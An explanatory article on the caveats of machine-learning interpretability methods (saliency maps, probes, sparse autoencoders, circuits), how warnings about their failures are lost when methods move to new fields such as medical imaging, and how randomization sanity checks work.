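# Sanity checks, benchmarks and checklists for carrying interpretability caveats to new fields and architectures

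## What interpretability methods claim, and what a caveat is

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what a neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. A neural network passes its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a stack of layers. Training sets the network's weights, which are the numbers each layer uses in its calculations. Each input also produces its own set of intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect all these numbers, but they aren't labeled with what they mean. Researchers use interpretability methods to try to turn them into statements that people can use.

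Much of the early interpretability work came from separate research communities, mainly computer vision and language processing, and researchers have since applied the methods to models their inventors never tested. They have also found conditions under which each method gives wrong results, but people who adopt a method do not automatically learn about those conditions.

### Four families of methods

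A saliency map, also called an attribution, scores each part of one input to a model, such as each pixel of an image. The usual claim is that the high-scoring parts are the ones that mattered to the output. In the simplest version, the score is the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$, where $S$ is the model's score for a class (say, "bird") and $x$ is the input. The gradient measures how much the class score would change if one pixel changed slightly.

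A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the tense of a verb, from a model's activations. Researchers train it on activations labelled with the correct answers and report its accuracy on new examples. A linear probe has the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the technique, describes how people take high accuracy to mean that the representation is of good quality for that property, or that the information is readable or extractable. Some make the stronger claim that a linear probe reveals features that the model itself uses.

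A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in a large collection of activations from one place in a model and learns to rewrite each of them as a sum of a few directions from a big dictionary. Each dictionary element is a latent. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation, $z$ lists how strongly each latent is active, and $\lambda$ sets the price of switching latents on. The output is the dictionary plus, for any input, a short list of active latents, and the usual claim is that the latents match concepts the model works with. Since a dictionary can hold millions of latents, researchers often have a language model write the description of each one. The auto-interpretability score measures how well such a description predicts when the latent is active.

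A circuit is a subset of a model's components that someone claims carries out one behaviour. The search for it takes in the model, a set of prompts that exercise the behaviour and a measure of success $M$, and returns the components and the connections between them. The basic operation is activation patching. The researcher replaces the activations of some components $S$ with values from elsewhere, often from a run on an altered prompt, and records the effect

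$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]})),$$

where $f(x)$ is the normal run and the second term is the run with the substitute values $\tilde{h}$ in place. A large difference suggests that the components matter to the behaviour. "Carries out" is usually too strong, though: Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, put the share of behavioural variance that a circuit typically explains at 60 to 80%.

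### Faithful is not the same as convincing

All four kinds of output can look right but be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that many papers had conflated: plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) and faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model computes).

They illustrated the difference with an invented system that highlights words as an explanation of a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who work with this system do better at their task, because a silly-looking explanation is a good sign that the answer is wrong. Yet every highlight is random, so none reflects how the model reached its answer.

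Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the example is extreme, but its mechanism is ordinary. Any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users, whatever the model is computing internally. So neither a successful user study nor an expert's approval can establish that an explanation is faithful. Relying on the expert is especially problematic, because someone who could already tell whether the explanation matched the computation wouldn't need the explanation.

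Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, only tests for consequences that a faithful explanation ought to have. One such test is to delete the supposedly important words and see whether the model's decision changes. They also argued against classifying methods as either faithful or unfaithful, because every explanation simplifies and someone will always find a counterexample. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, and allowed that it might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

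### What a caveat is

A caveat is a documented condition under which an interpretability method gives a misleading result. Each family has several.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones and found that the saliency maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular technique, stayed the same. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy used probes to recover verb tense from models trained on a task where tense was of no use. A sparse autoencoder can have a latent for "words that start with S" that fails to activate on "short" because a narrower latent for that one word has absorbed part of its direction, which Barez and colleagues describe as feature absorption. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes in its review of failures that a researcher studying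 circuits can remove a component that normally produces a behaviour and see no change in that behaviour, because a redundant pathway compensates.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts interpretability failures by their statistical cause, such as random variation between runs or several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. Someone moving a method to a new model needs them sorted instead by whether the method, the claim or the setting has to be checked again.

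**Caveats about the method** concern what the procedure responds to. Guided Backpropagation is a clear example, because its map looks the same for a trained network and a scrambled one, and so can't help anyone find a fault in the trained network. Adebayo and colleagues call this an invariance, meaning a change to the model or the data that leaves a method's output the same. Every method has invariances, and one is a reason to reject the method only when it conflicts with the task. This one conflicts with debugging, which depends on the model's weights. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants the outline of a bird in a photograph, and an edge detector draws a very similar picture without using a model at all.

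**Caveats about the claim** arise when the method works as designed but the conclusion goes beyond what the method measured. The tense experiment is an example, because nothing in it malfunctions. It used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Ravichander and colleagues filtered a standard dataset down to 69,652 training pairs in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a model choose the answer. They trained sentence encoders on this data, froze them, and trained a probe to tell past from present on other sentences.

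A probe predicted tense with 82.79% accuracy from an encoder trained on data where tense could not help it. When the same encoder was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data with mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.93%. Guessing gives 50%. Across the four encoders tested, accuracy on tense never differed by more than two percentage points between the two training regimes. Someone who saw only the probe's score could not tell whether a model could benefit from tense.

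Much of the information came from the word vectors the encoders started with, which another system had learned beforehand. On the full, unfiltered dataset, starting with random vectors instead cut the same encoder's tense accuracy from about 82% to about 61%, which is still above chance. The evidence is limited because the encoders were small and of a type that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have since displaced. The automatic tense labels also matched the probing benchmark's own labels only about 89% of the time, so the past-only data probably included some sentences that weren't in the past tense. Those sentences would hardly explain why the two scores were only a seventh of a point apart.

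*What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the distinction between information available in a representation and information the model causally uses well established. Researchers can address a caveat of this kind with a weaker claim ("tense is decodable from this layer") or a further experiment in which they alter the information and observe the effect on the output, but not with a better probe.

**Caveats about the setting** apply when a result is sound but its evidence comes from a different setting than the one of interest. Most of the evidence on how variants of sparse autoencoders compare comes from two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and Barez and colleagues regard its generality beyond them as unestablished. Their sharper example is the cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that replaces one type of layer throughout a model. When researchers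 replaced every layer of that type in an 18-layer transformer, the altered model's top choice for the next token (roughly, the next word) matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The test texts were short and resembled the transcoder's training data. Researchers have largely not explored how the figure would change for a 70-billion-parameter model or for other kinds of text, and Barez and colleagues advise verifying fidelity on the target model and the specific task before drawing strong conclusions.

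One result can raise more than one kind of caveat, and each caveat comes from a particular setting. The warning about Guided Backpropagation comes from work on particular image classifiers, and the warning about tense comes from work on small encoders of English sentences. On an unfamiliar architecture, the known failure may be milder or worse, or there may be a new, undocumented one.

### Four remedies

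Researchers have answered these problems in four ways.

A *randomization test* runs the method on a model or dataset whose learned structure the tester has destroyed, and checks whether the output changes. The tester compares the trained model with a *null model*, which is the scrambled model or any other model that lacks the mechanism in question. The equivalent for probes is a *control task*, which has random labels, so any accuracy the probe reaches comes from its own capacity to learn arbitrary patterns. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 70% on the control task has a selectivity of 20 points.

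*Faithfulness benchmarks* score many methods on the same models and tasks, often by intervening on the parts that an explanation singles out and measuring the effect on the output. *Reseed noise* is the spread in scores from scoring the same object with different random seeds. A gap between two methods that is smaller than this spread is weak evidence that one is more faithful.

*Ground-truth models* are models or synthetic datasets that researchers build with a known correct explanation, so they can check a method's answer against it.

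*Reporting checklists* list what researchers must disclose about a study. Under the checklist in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers state which question the explanation is meant to answer, report the remaining error and the uncertainty, and test the finding against explicit null models.

### When a caveat counts as carried

A remedy helps later users only if it changes what they do. A caveat is therefore *carried* only when later users run a test that can detect the failure on their own model, report the result, and limit their claim accordingly.

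In a hypothetical case, a team probes a speech-recognition model, predicts the speaker's accent from a middle layer with 90% accuracy, and writes that the model relies on accent when it transcribes. In the limitations paragraph, the team cites Ravichander and colleagues, who found that some sentence encoders held information they did not need. The citation is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of this speech model, and the team has not changed its claim about reliance to account for it.

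Running a test is not enough either, if it is the wrong test. The team might add a control task and report high selectivity. That would answer the worry that the probe had memorised its labels, which is a different failure. In the tense experiment the words that signalled tense did not overlap between the probe's training and test sentences, so memorised words could not explain the score, and the information still had no bearing on the task. A test able to detect unused information has to interfere with the model. One option is *amnesic probing*, which removes the probe's direction $w$ from the activations,

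$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

and then measures how much worse the model does its job, here how many more transcription errors it makes. The team would want to compare the damage with what the removal of a random direction does.

If errors rise well beyond that comparison, the claim about reliance has some support, though the removal may also have damaged other information. If errors do not rise, the team can claim only that "accent is decodable from this layer". It cannot conclude that the model ignores accent, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn about both problems. A team carries the caveat if it runs the test on its own model, reports the result and limits its claim to what the result supports, even if it has never heard of the 2020 paper. Reporting an unwelcome result in an appendix is not enough if the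 headline stays the same.

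## How warnings are lost when a method changes hands

A team can test for a known failure only if someone on the team has heard of it. The team may not have heard of it because the people who found it published where the team doesn't read, or because the team learned the method from a paper or software package that left it out and reviewers didn't ask about it. Some of these explanations are supported by quantitative evidence, while others rest on little more than anecdote.

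### Two communities studying the same models

The best-documented separation is between two groups of language model researchers who study the internals of the same models with similar methods but read different literature. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how they separated.

The older group grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the field behind machine translation and question answering. Its members were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016, founded the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and got their own track at the field's main conference in 2020. By then they had argued at length about probes. Critics had pointed out that many probing studies lacked proper baselines, and that some probes seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones.

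The younger group started in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. The aim was to reverse-engineer a network's computations, as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program. Saliency maps dominated interpretability in vision at the time, and scepticism about them was growing, partly because of the randomization experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. Olah has since confirmed that he chose the term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency. In 2021 the series turned to language models. Many of the newcomers to this work had no background in NLP, or even in machine learning, and came because they worried that language models could threaten human survival.

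These newcomers had inherited a reason to distrust saliency maps but had no particular reason to know about the problems with probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular beginners' guides often start their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022, several years after the main arguments about probing baselines. NLP researchers complained about this on social media, where Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

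The loss of these warnings affected the research itself, as well as causing hurt feelings about citations. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the older criticisms of probing also apply to the linear probes and sparse autoencoders of mechanistic work, including the lack of evidence that the model uses what the method finds. In 2024 researchers were proposing to validate sparse autoencoders by intervening on the model, as NLP researchers had done for probes in 2018 and 2021.

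The mechanistic interpretability community, which had named itself in opposition to saliency, later returned to gradient-based attribution as one of its tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe record this return but not whether the researchers ran any randomization tests, so it doesn't prove that anyone forgot a caveat. Using a gradient to estimate what an internal component contributes may also raise different problems from overlaying one on a photograph.

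Their history draws on papers, guides and tweets. It shows that people missed earlier work, but not how often this led to a wrong claim. There is also evidence that interpretability research reaches people who work on other topics. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from everything published at two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023. Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other topics. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Only nine said that interpretability research had no effect on their work.

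The citation graph is good evidence that NLP researchers in general read interpretability papers. It is weaker evidence about the split that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, because it starts from NLP conferences and leaves out the forums and company blogs where much mechanistic work appeared. A citation also doesn't show that the reader took in a warning, and influential interpretability papers were most often cited as background. When Mosbach and colleagues asked what the field lacked, 10% of the answers mentioned agreement on which methods are reliable. Even a newcomer who read all the right journals would not find an agreed list of caveats in them.

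### Critics have fewer readers than their targets

Even within a single literature, readers of a paper often miss the criticism of it. In *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) collected over 3,000 "critical letters", which are short papers that a journal publishes to dispute an earlier one. The letters came from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the physics journals of the American Physical Society. They deliberately chose prominent journals, where criticism had the best chance of being read.

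They paired each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal and field, of about the same age and with about as many citations when the letter came out. They then compared how much the citations grew over the next three years, so a paper that went from 10 citations to 40 would score 4. In four of the five journal groups, growth did not differ significantly between criticised papers and their partners. In the fifth, a set of specialist physics journals, citations to the criticised papers grew slightly more, though that difference would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

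According to Chen and colleagues, the most likely explanation is that few people see the letters. For the general journals, only about 10% of the papers that cited a criticised paper in the first years after the letter also cited the letter. For the physics journals it was about 15%, and both shares fell over time. Researchers who cited both tended to work on topics closer to that of the criticised paper. For *Nature*, their papers averaged the 59th percentile of similarity to the criticised paper, where the 50th would mean no relationship.

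The similarity figure bears most directly on methods that change fields, though the effect is modest and was measured from titles alone. Distant readers do seem to miss criticism more often, but co-citation is so low overall that most of the closer ones must have failed to cite the letter too.

It is hard to say how far this carries over to machine learning, because the sample contains no machine-learning conference. A critic in that field usually writes a full paper about a whole family of methods, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and such a paper can become far better known than a letter. But a journal can link a letter from the page of the paper it disputes, while there is no equally obvious place to link a warning about saliency maps in general.

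Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no data on who read the letters. A researcher may read one, find it unconvincing and not cite it. A citation also doesn't guarantee that a researcher understood the warning. Chen and colleagues mention a critical article that other researchers frequently cited in *support* of the paper it criticised.

### Warnings outside the literature

Some caveats never appear where a citation database could count them. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in that community argued against academic publication altogether because they thought it would advance dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know the community existed.

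A radiologist who searches a medical database for problems with a method will not find a warning posted on a Slack server. Nobody knows how many warnings this affects. Chen and colleagues excluded blogs, social media and private correspondence. Mosbach and colleagues excluded forum posts from their graph, although some of their survey respondents named posts that had influenced them. The evidence therefore shows where people wrote, but not what mistakes others made because they didn't read it. The problem has probably eased, because mechanistic researchers now publish more at general machine-learning conferences.

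### What method papers leave out and reviewers let through

People who take up a new method usually start from the paper that introduced it, which is often a poor place to learn about its failures. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes how early work on saliency maps compared methods mainly by how the pictures looked. The plain gradient gives a noisy map, and a series of refinements gave cleaner ones. One of these, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from many noisy copies of an image. The SmoothGrad paper openly states that, with no ground truth to compare against, "we follow prior work and focus on two aspects of qualitative evaluation". Other people documented failures in later papers, but the original paper remains unchanged.

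Software probably makes the loss of warnings worse. A gradient map takes a single backward pass and can be computed for any differentiable model. The code therefore returns a picture without an error message, even if nobody has validated the method on that model. This argument is based on how the software works, not on measurements of what users know.

Reviewers could catch the omission. The largest count of cases they might have caught comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of published papers and preprints. Of these, 253 mentioned some kind of human testing in their titles or abstracts. They read the 253, dropped 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had evaluated the explanations with people.

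The 0.7% depends heavily on the search terms. To make the shortlist, a paper's title or abstract needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". An abstract that said "twelve radiologists rated our explanations" would not have matched. Nobody checked the other 18,001 papers for human studies, so the figure is best treated as a lower bound. The search also left out workshop papers, review articles and anything not in English.

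Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the rate to only 7%. Yet they cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from top AI conferences, in which a fifth of the papers included a user evaluation of their explanations. The samples differ, but a gap that large suggests the keywords missed many papers.

The Nauta survey is also better evidence about reviewers than Suh and colleagues' total, which includes more than 4,000 preprints that may never have been reviewed. One in three of the Nauta papers supported the explanations with anecdotal evidence only, and all of them had passed review at a competitive conference. Neither count is much evidence of whether papers heeded a particular caveat, since a paper with an excellent user study may still have skipped the test that the caveat calls for.

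### The same cycle in three fields

Chaszczewicz argues that these omissions form a recurring pattern. Researchers present a method in a simple setting, without guarantees for real tasks. Others then evaluate it more thoroughly and find that it is unreliable. Further evaluations contradict one another, leaving it unclear which version of the method to use for which task. She traces this pattern through saliency maps for images, attention weights for text, and explanations for models of graphs.

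Attention is a model component that gives each word in a sentence a weight, and researchers had begun highlighting the words with the largest weights to explain the model's output. Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in 2019. In one of their examples, a model reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and must answer where Sandra is. The second "garden" gets the largest weight, which looks sensible, but Jain and Wallace could shift the focus to a word in the sentence about John with hardly any change in the output.

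Wiegreffe and Pinter replied within the year that this test was too easy to fail. They set aside datasets where the model did as well with equal weights on every word, since attention can't explain much when the model doesn't need it. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each example. When Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a single model to produce misleading weights across a whole dataset, the weights stayed closer to the originals. Other researchers then pointed out that all these experiments used one type of language task. The debate was still going when Chaszczewicz wrote.

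Explanation methods proved hard to test even on graph neural networks, which work on data such as molecules and should have been the easy case. GNNExplainer, the first method made for these networks, was tested in 2019 on random graphs with a known pattern planted inside, such as a small house shape, which a good explanation was supposed to pick out. In 2021 Faber and colleagues showed that the network may not need the house. If the house marks one class and another shape marks the second, the network can look only for the other shape and answer "house" whenever it is absent. An explanation that ignores the house is then correct, but the benchmark counts it as a failure. Later comparisons disagreed about which method was best. One group drew up a decision tree for choosing an explanation method, but the best method on the next dataset they tried was not one the tree recommended.

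Chaszczewicz chose these three stories to illustrate a pattern and doesn't count the methods that escaped it. But the last stage of the cycle does help explain why a newcomer might miss a caveat even when the warnings are easy to find. A diligent search for warnings about attention will turn up both *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation*, so there may be no settled caveat to pass on.

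### Saliency maps in medical imaging

Medical imaging has the fullest record of a saliency method being used in a new field. A classifier that detects pneumonia gives doctors only a label and a confidence score, so a heatmap over the X-ray is an attractive addition.

The warning reached medical imaging early. Adebayo, one of the people who first gave it, was a co-author of *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, in which Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. They compared the methods with networks trained specifically to locate pneumonia or pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung). All eight methods failed at least one of the study's criteria and were worse than the dedicated networks at finding the abnormality. Most also gave less repeatable results. Arun and colleagues, whose paper appeared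 in a journal in 2021, advised anyone who wants to locate disease to train a model to do so.

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating abnormalities on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) describes how two radiologists outlined each abnormality and three others marked the same images to set a human benchmark. One measure was the hit rate, which *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) defines as how often the most representative point of a saliency map falls inside the outlined region. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a network's late layers, was the best of the seven methods but still fell short of the radiologists.

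*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reported similar results for Grad-CAM on 520 findings from the Stanford data. The peak of the map fell inside the outlined region for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and for 38.1% with ViT-B/16, a transformer. The rate for radiologists was 88.8%. On images from two hospitals in Vietnam, the rates were 32.7% for DenseNet-121 and 22.4% for ViT-B/16. A reader who knew only that Grad-CAM was the best of seven methods would not have expected rates this low.

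These studies test whether a doctor can use the map to find the disease, which is how many people in the field would want to use it. A low hit rate does not prove that the map is unfaithful, because the classifier may be relying on something outside the diseased area, in which case a faithful map should miss that area.

Hit rates can also be misleadingly high. In the same 2026 study, DenseNet-121 found enlarged hearts at the US National Institutes of Health 96.4% of the time, but a heart is large and sits in much the same place in every chest X-ray. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* addresses this by scoring a box of the same size in a different position. The displaced box's score is not evidence that anything was located, and the same goes for boxes drawn by radiologists.

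Medical imaging researchers have had specific warnings from their own field since 2020, but these have had little visible effect on practice. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) found that most papers on glaucoma, an eye disease, simply showed heatmaps for a few example images. When they tested nine saliency methods on 20 networks, the highlighted regions generally didn't match the ones doctors use for diagnosis.

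Three recent reviews give rates for other specialties: *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, and *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*.

| Review | What counted as a test of the explanation | Studies that did it |
|---|---|---|
| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* | A quantitative score for the map itself | 4 of 32 (12.5%) |
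| *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* | Any quantitative evaluation | 8 of 61 (13.1%) |
| *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* | Comparison with marked regions or lesions | 6 of 61 (9.8%) |
| *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* | Validation by experts or users | 104 (28%) |
| *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* | Validation of any kind | 193 (52%) |

Much of the spread probably comes from the definitions. The 52% for cancer includes approval by clinicians, which can't establish faithfulness, while none of the eight quantitative evaluations in dentistry met that review's definition of a faithfulness test. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* also found that researchers studied heatmaps more than any other explanation, but mostly asked clinicians for their opinions of the maps and seldom measured whether the maps changed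 decisions. In an older count cited in *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, measurement was more common than expert opinion, with 35% of studies using computational metrics alone, 8% using medical experts and 5% using both. None of these figures separates out randomization tests, so the share of medical studies that ran one could be smaller still.

Some authors respond to the problem. In *StoneXAI-Net*, Karthick and Chowdhary (2026) criticize papers on kidney stones for demonstrating their explanations without assessing them. They also object to the circular practice of using a heatmap to train a model to outline stones, then presenting the same heatmap as evidence that the model uses the right part of the image. They check their own system's explanations with an attribution method that was not used to produce the training labels, and test how the prediction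 changes when the highlighted pixels are removed.

### Forgotten, or judged irrelevant?

Some researchers who skip a test may know about it but have decided that the caveat does not apply, which can be a sound decision. Chaszczewicz cites Yona and Greenfeld, who argued that a failed randomization test does not show that a saliency method ignores the model's weights in general. The result depends on the combination of method, network and task, and on some tasks the architecture alone can be enough to produce a convincing picture. A researcher with a different task could reasonably conclude that someone else's failed test is weak evidence about how the method behaves on theirs.

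*Hierarchical Multimodal Fusion of Multi-Sequence MRI and Clinical Metadata*, a study of shoulder injuries, looks like a case of this. Its authors say that their heatmaps are only qualitative checks and don't prove that the model reasons like a radiologist, and they rest their conclusions on test accuracy instead. This is the kind of limited claim a caveat should produce. But although they evidently knew that heatmaps can mislead, they erased everything outside the body from the maps before showing them, to stop the maps from giving importance to empty background. If the model was using the background, this step removed the evidence.

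The survey figures cannot separate ignorance from judgement. Let $k$ be the share of authors who know a caveat and $r$ the share of those who then run the test for it. If nobody runs the test by accident, the share of papers that contain it is

$$t = k \times r.$$

Suppose that $t$ is 12.5%, the rate of quantitative evaluation in the review of 3D imaging. It could be that only one author in eight knows the caveat and all of them act on it, in which case it would help to tell the rest. It could also be that every author knows the caveat and seven in eight choose not to act on it. Then it would be more useful to ask whether their reasons are good.

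An experiment could distinguish ignorance of the caveat from a judgement that it is irrelevant. A journal could send a short warning to a random half of the researchers who submit papers with saliency maps, which would push $k$ close to 1 in that half. If ignorance was the problem, many more of those researchers should add the test. If they had already considered the caveat, the warning would change little, and they should be able to give their reasons when asked. Someone could then run the skipped tests on the researchers' own models. The method would pass on the models of those who had judged well. If it failed as often as elsewhere, the judgement of irrelevance was a mistake, or an excuse made up afterwards.

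No study appears to have done this for an interpretability caveat, and Chen and colleagues lacked the same information about who had read the critical letters. The closest evidence comes from the survey by Suh and colleagues. Eleven of their 253 shortlisted papers cited a well-known 2017 critique by Miller and colleagues, which had complained that explainable-AI researchers don't test their explanations on people. Six of the eleven (55%) ran a human evaluation, compared with 54% of the on-topic papers as a whole. In this sample, authors who cited the warning were no more likely to act on it, but eleven papers are too few to settle the question, and a citation doesn't prove that the authors read the critique closely.

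## Randomizing the model to test saliency maps

The warning about Guided Backpropagation came from an experiment that anyone with a copy of a model can repeat. Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests, one that randomizes the network's weights and one that randomizes the labels it trains on. Other researchers have since found several ways that a good method can fail these tests and a useless one can pass.

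### How the tests work

The weight test starts with a trained classifier and some images. The tester computes a saliency map for each image, replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, and computes the maps again. The tester then does the same to each layer below in turn, down to the one that receives the pixels, until nothing the network learned is left. This procedure is called cascading randomization. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the others trained, which shows how much a map depends on each layer.

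In the label test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a photograph of a bird may be labeled "teapot", and trains a second network with the same architecture on them. Large networks can memorize such labels, and those in the study reached over 95% accuracy on the training images while doing no better than chance on new ones. The tester then compares the second network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps match, they can't explain how images relate to labels, because the second network had no such relationship to learn.

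Both tests produce pairs of maps, and the tester has to measure how alike they are. The study used four measures:

- *Spearman correlation with absolute values* ranks the pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring plus and minus signs, and correlates the two rankings.
- *Spearman correlation without absolute values* keeps the signs, so a pixel that counts for the class ranks far from one that counts against it.
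- *SSIM* (structural similarity) compares the maps patch by patch on their average level, their contrast and how they vary together.
- *Histogram of gradients* compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

### What passed and what failed

Adebayo and colleagues mainly tested Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and randomized its weights in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Randomizing the weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, but not those from Guided Backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation map.

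Guided Backpropagation works like the plain gradient, except that on the way back from the class score to the pixels it discards every negative gradient at a ReLU, a common unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This makes the picture cleaner, but according to a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues that the study cites, it also partly reconstructs the input image, even in a network with random weights. In the label test, its maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, where a reader would expect to see them.

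Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. It compares the image $x$ with a baseline $\bar{x}$, usually a black image, and scores pixel $i$ as

$$(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $S$ is the class score. The integral averages the gradient along the way from the baseline to the image. In the study's example, a photograph of a small bird called a junco, the outline of the bird was still visible after many blocks of the network had random weights. SSIM, the histogram of gradients and the Spearman correlation with absolute values all registered the resemblance. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The map still marked the bird, but whether a given pixel counted for "junco" or against it no longer had anything to do with the trained network.

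So people can tell a trained network from a randomized one by the signed values in an integrated gradients map, but they may not be able to from a single-colour heatmap, which drops the signs.

### A five-pixel example

The outline survives because the formula multiplies the gradient by the image. The effect is easiest to see in a simpler relative, input times gradient, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient. Take an invented strip of five pixels, three black (0) and two white (1):

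| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Map, random network | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The two maps disagree at the white pixels, where the signs are opposite and the order of importance is reversed, but both are zero at the three black pixels. With absolute values, the three tied zeros share rank 2, so the rankings are (2, 2, 2, 5, 4) and (2, 2, 2, 4, 5), and their Spearman correlation is 0.875. No other random weights could give a lower correlation, as long as the gradients at the white pixels aren't zero, because a reversed order is already the worst case. With the signs kept, the correlation between the same two maps is −1.

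Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, found this effect in real digit images, which are typically nearly 80% black. They had invented integrated gradients with Qiqi Yan, so they had a stake in the result, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Two random positive maps that share zeros at half of their pixels already have a Spearman correlation above 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the nonzero pixels, the correlation between trained and randomized maps dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then leveled off at about 0.4.

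It stopped there because brightness is still a factor in every score. In a response to an early workshop version of the study, researchers multiplied an image by one set of random numbers and then by another, and the two products had an average correlation of 0.424. A map with no learned content would therefore get a correlation of about 0.4. When the researchers kept the signs, the correlation went to zero. The full version of the study reports correlations with and without signs.

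Maps from such a method should be compared with the image multiplied by noise. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures by comparing maps with pure noise, which gave similarities close to zero. Pure noise lacks the map's black background, so this calibration makes 0.4 look like a sign of insensitivity when it is the lowest score the method could be expected to reach.

The simplest fix is to leave the multiplier out. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, left it out on Inception, and the maps looked random from the third randomized layer on. Their SSIM with the original maps was about half that of the version with the multiplier. On BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive from negative sentences, both versions changed when the weights did. A word enters BERT as a long list of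 numbers, and the method adds up the scores across the list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel, and the list has no visual structure that could show up in the scores.

The warning about integrated gradients on photographs did not hold for text, at least on this model. The evidence comes from one text classifier and about ten examples, so it doesn't show that the method is safe for language models in general. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier, which takes little extra compute because both versions use the same gradients.

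### Whether the task decides the result

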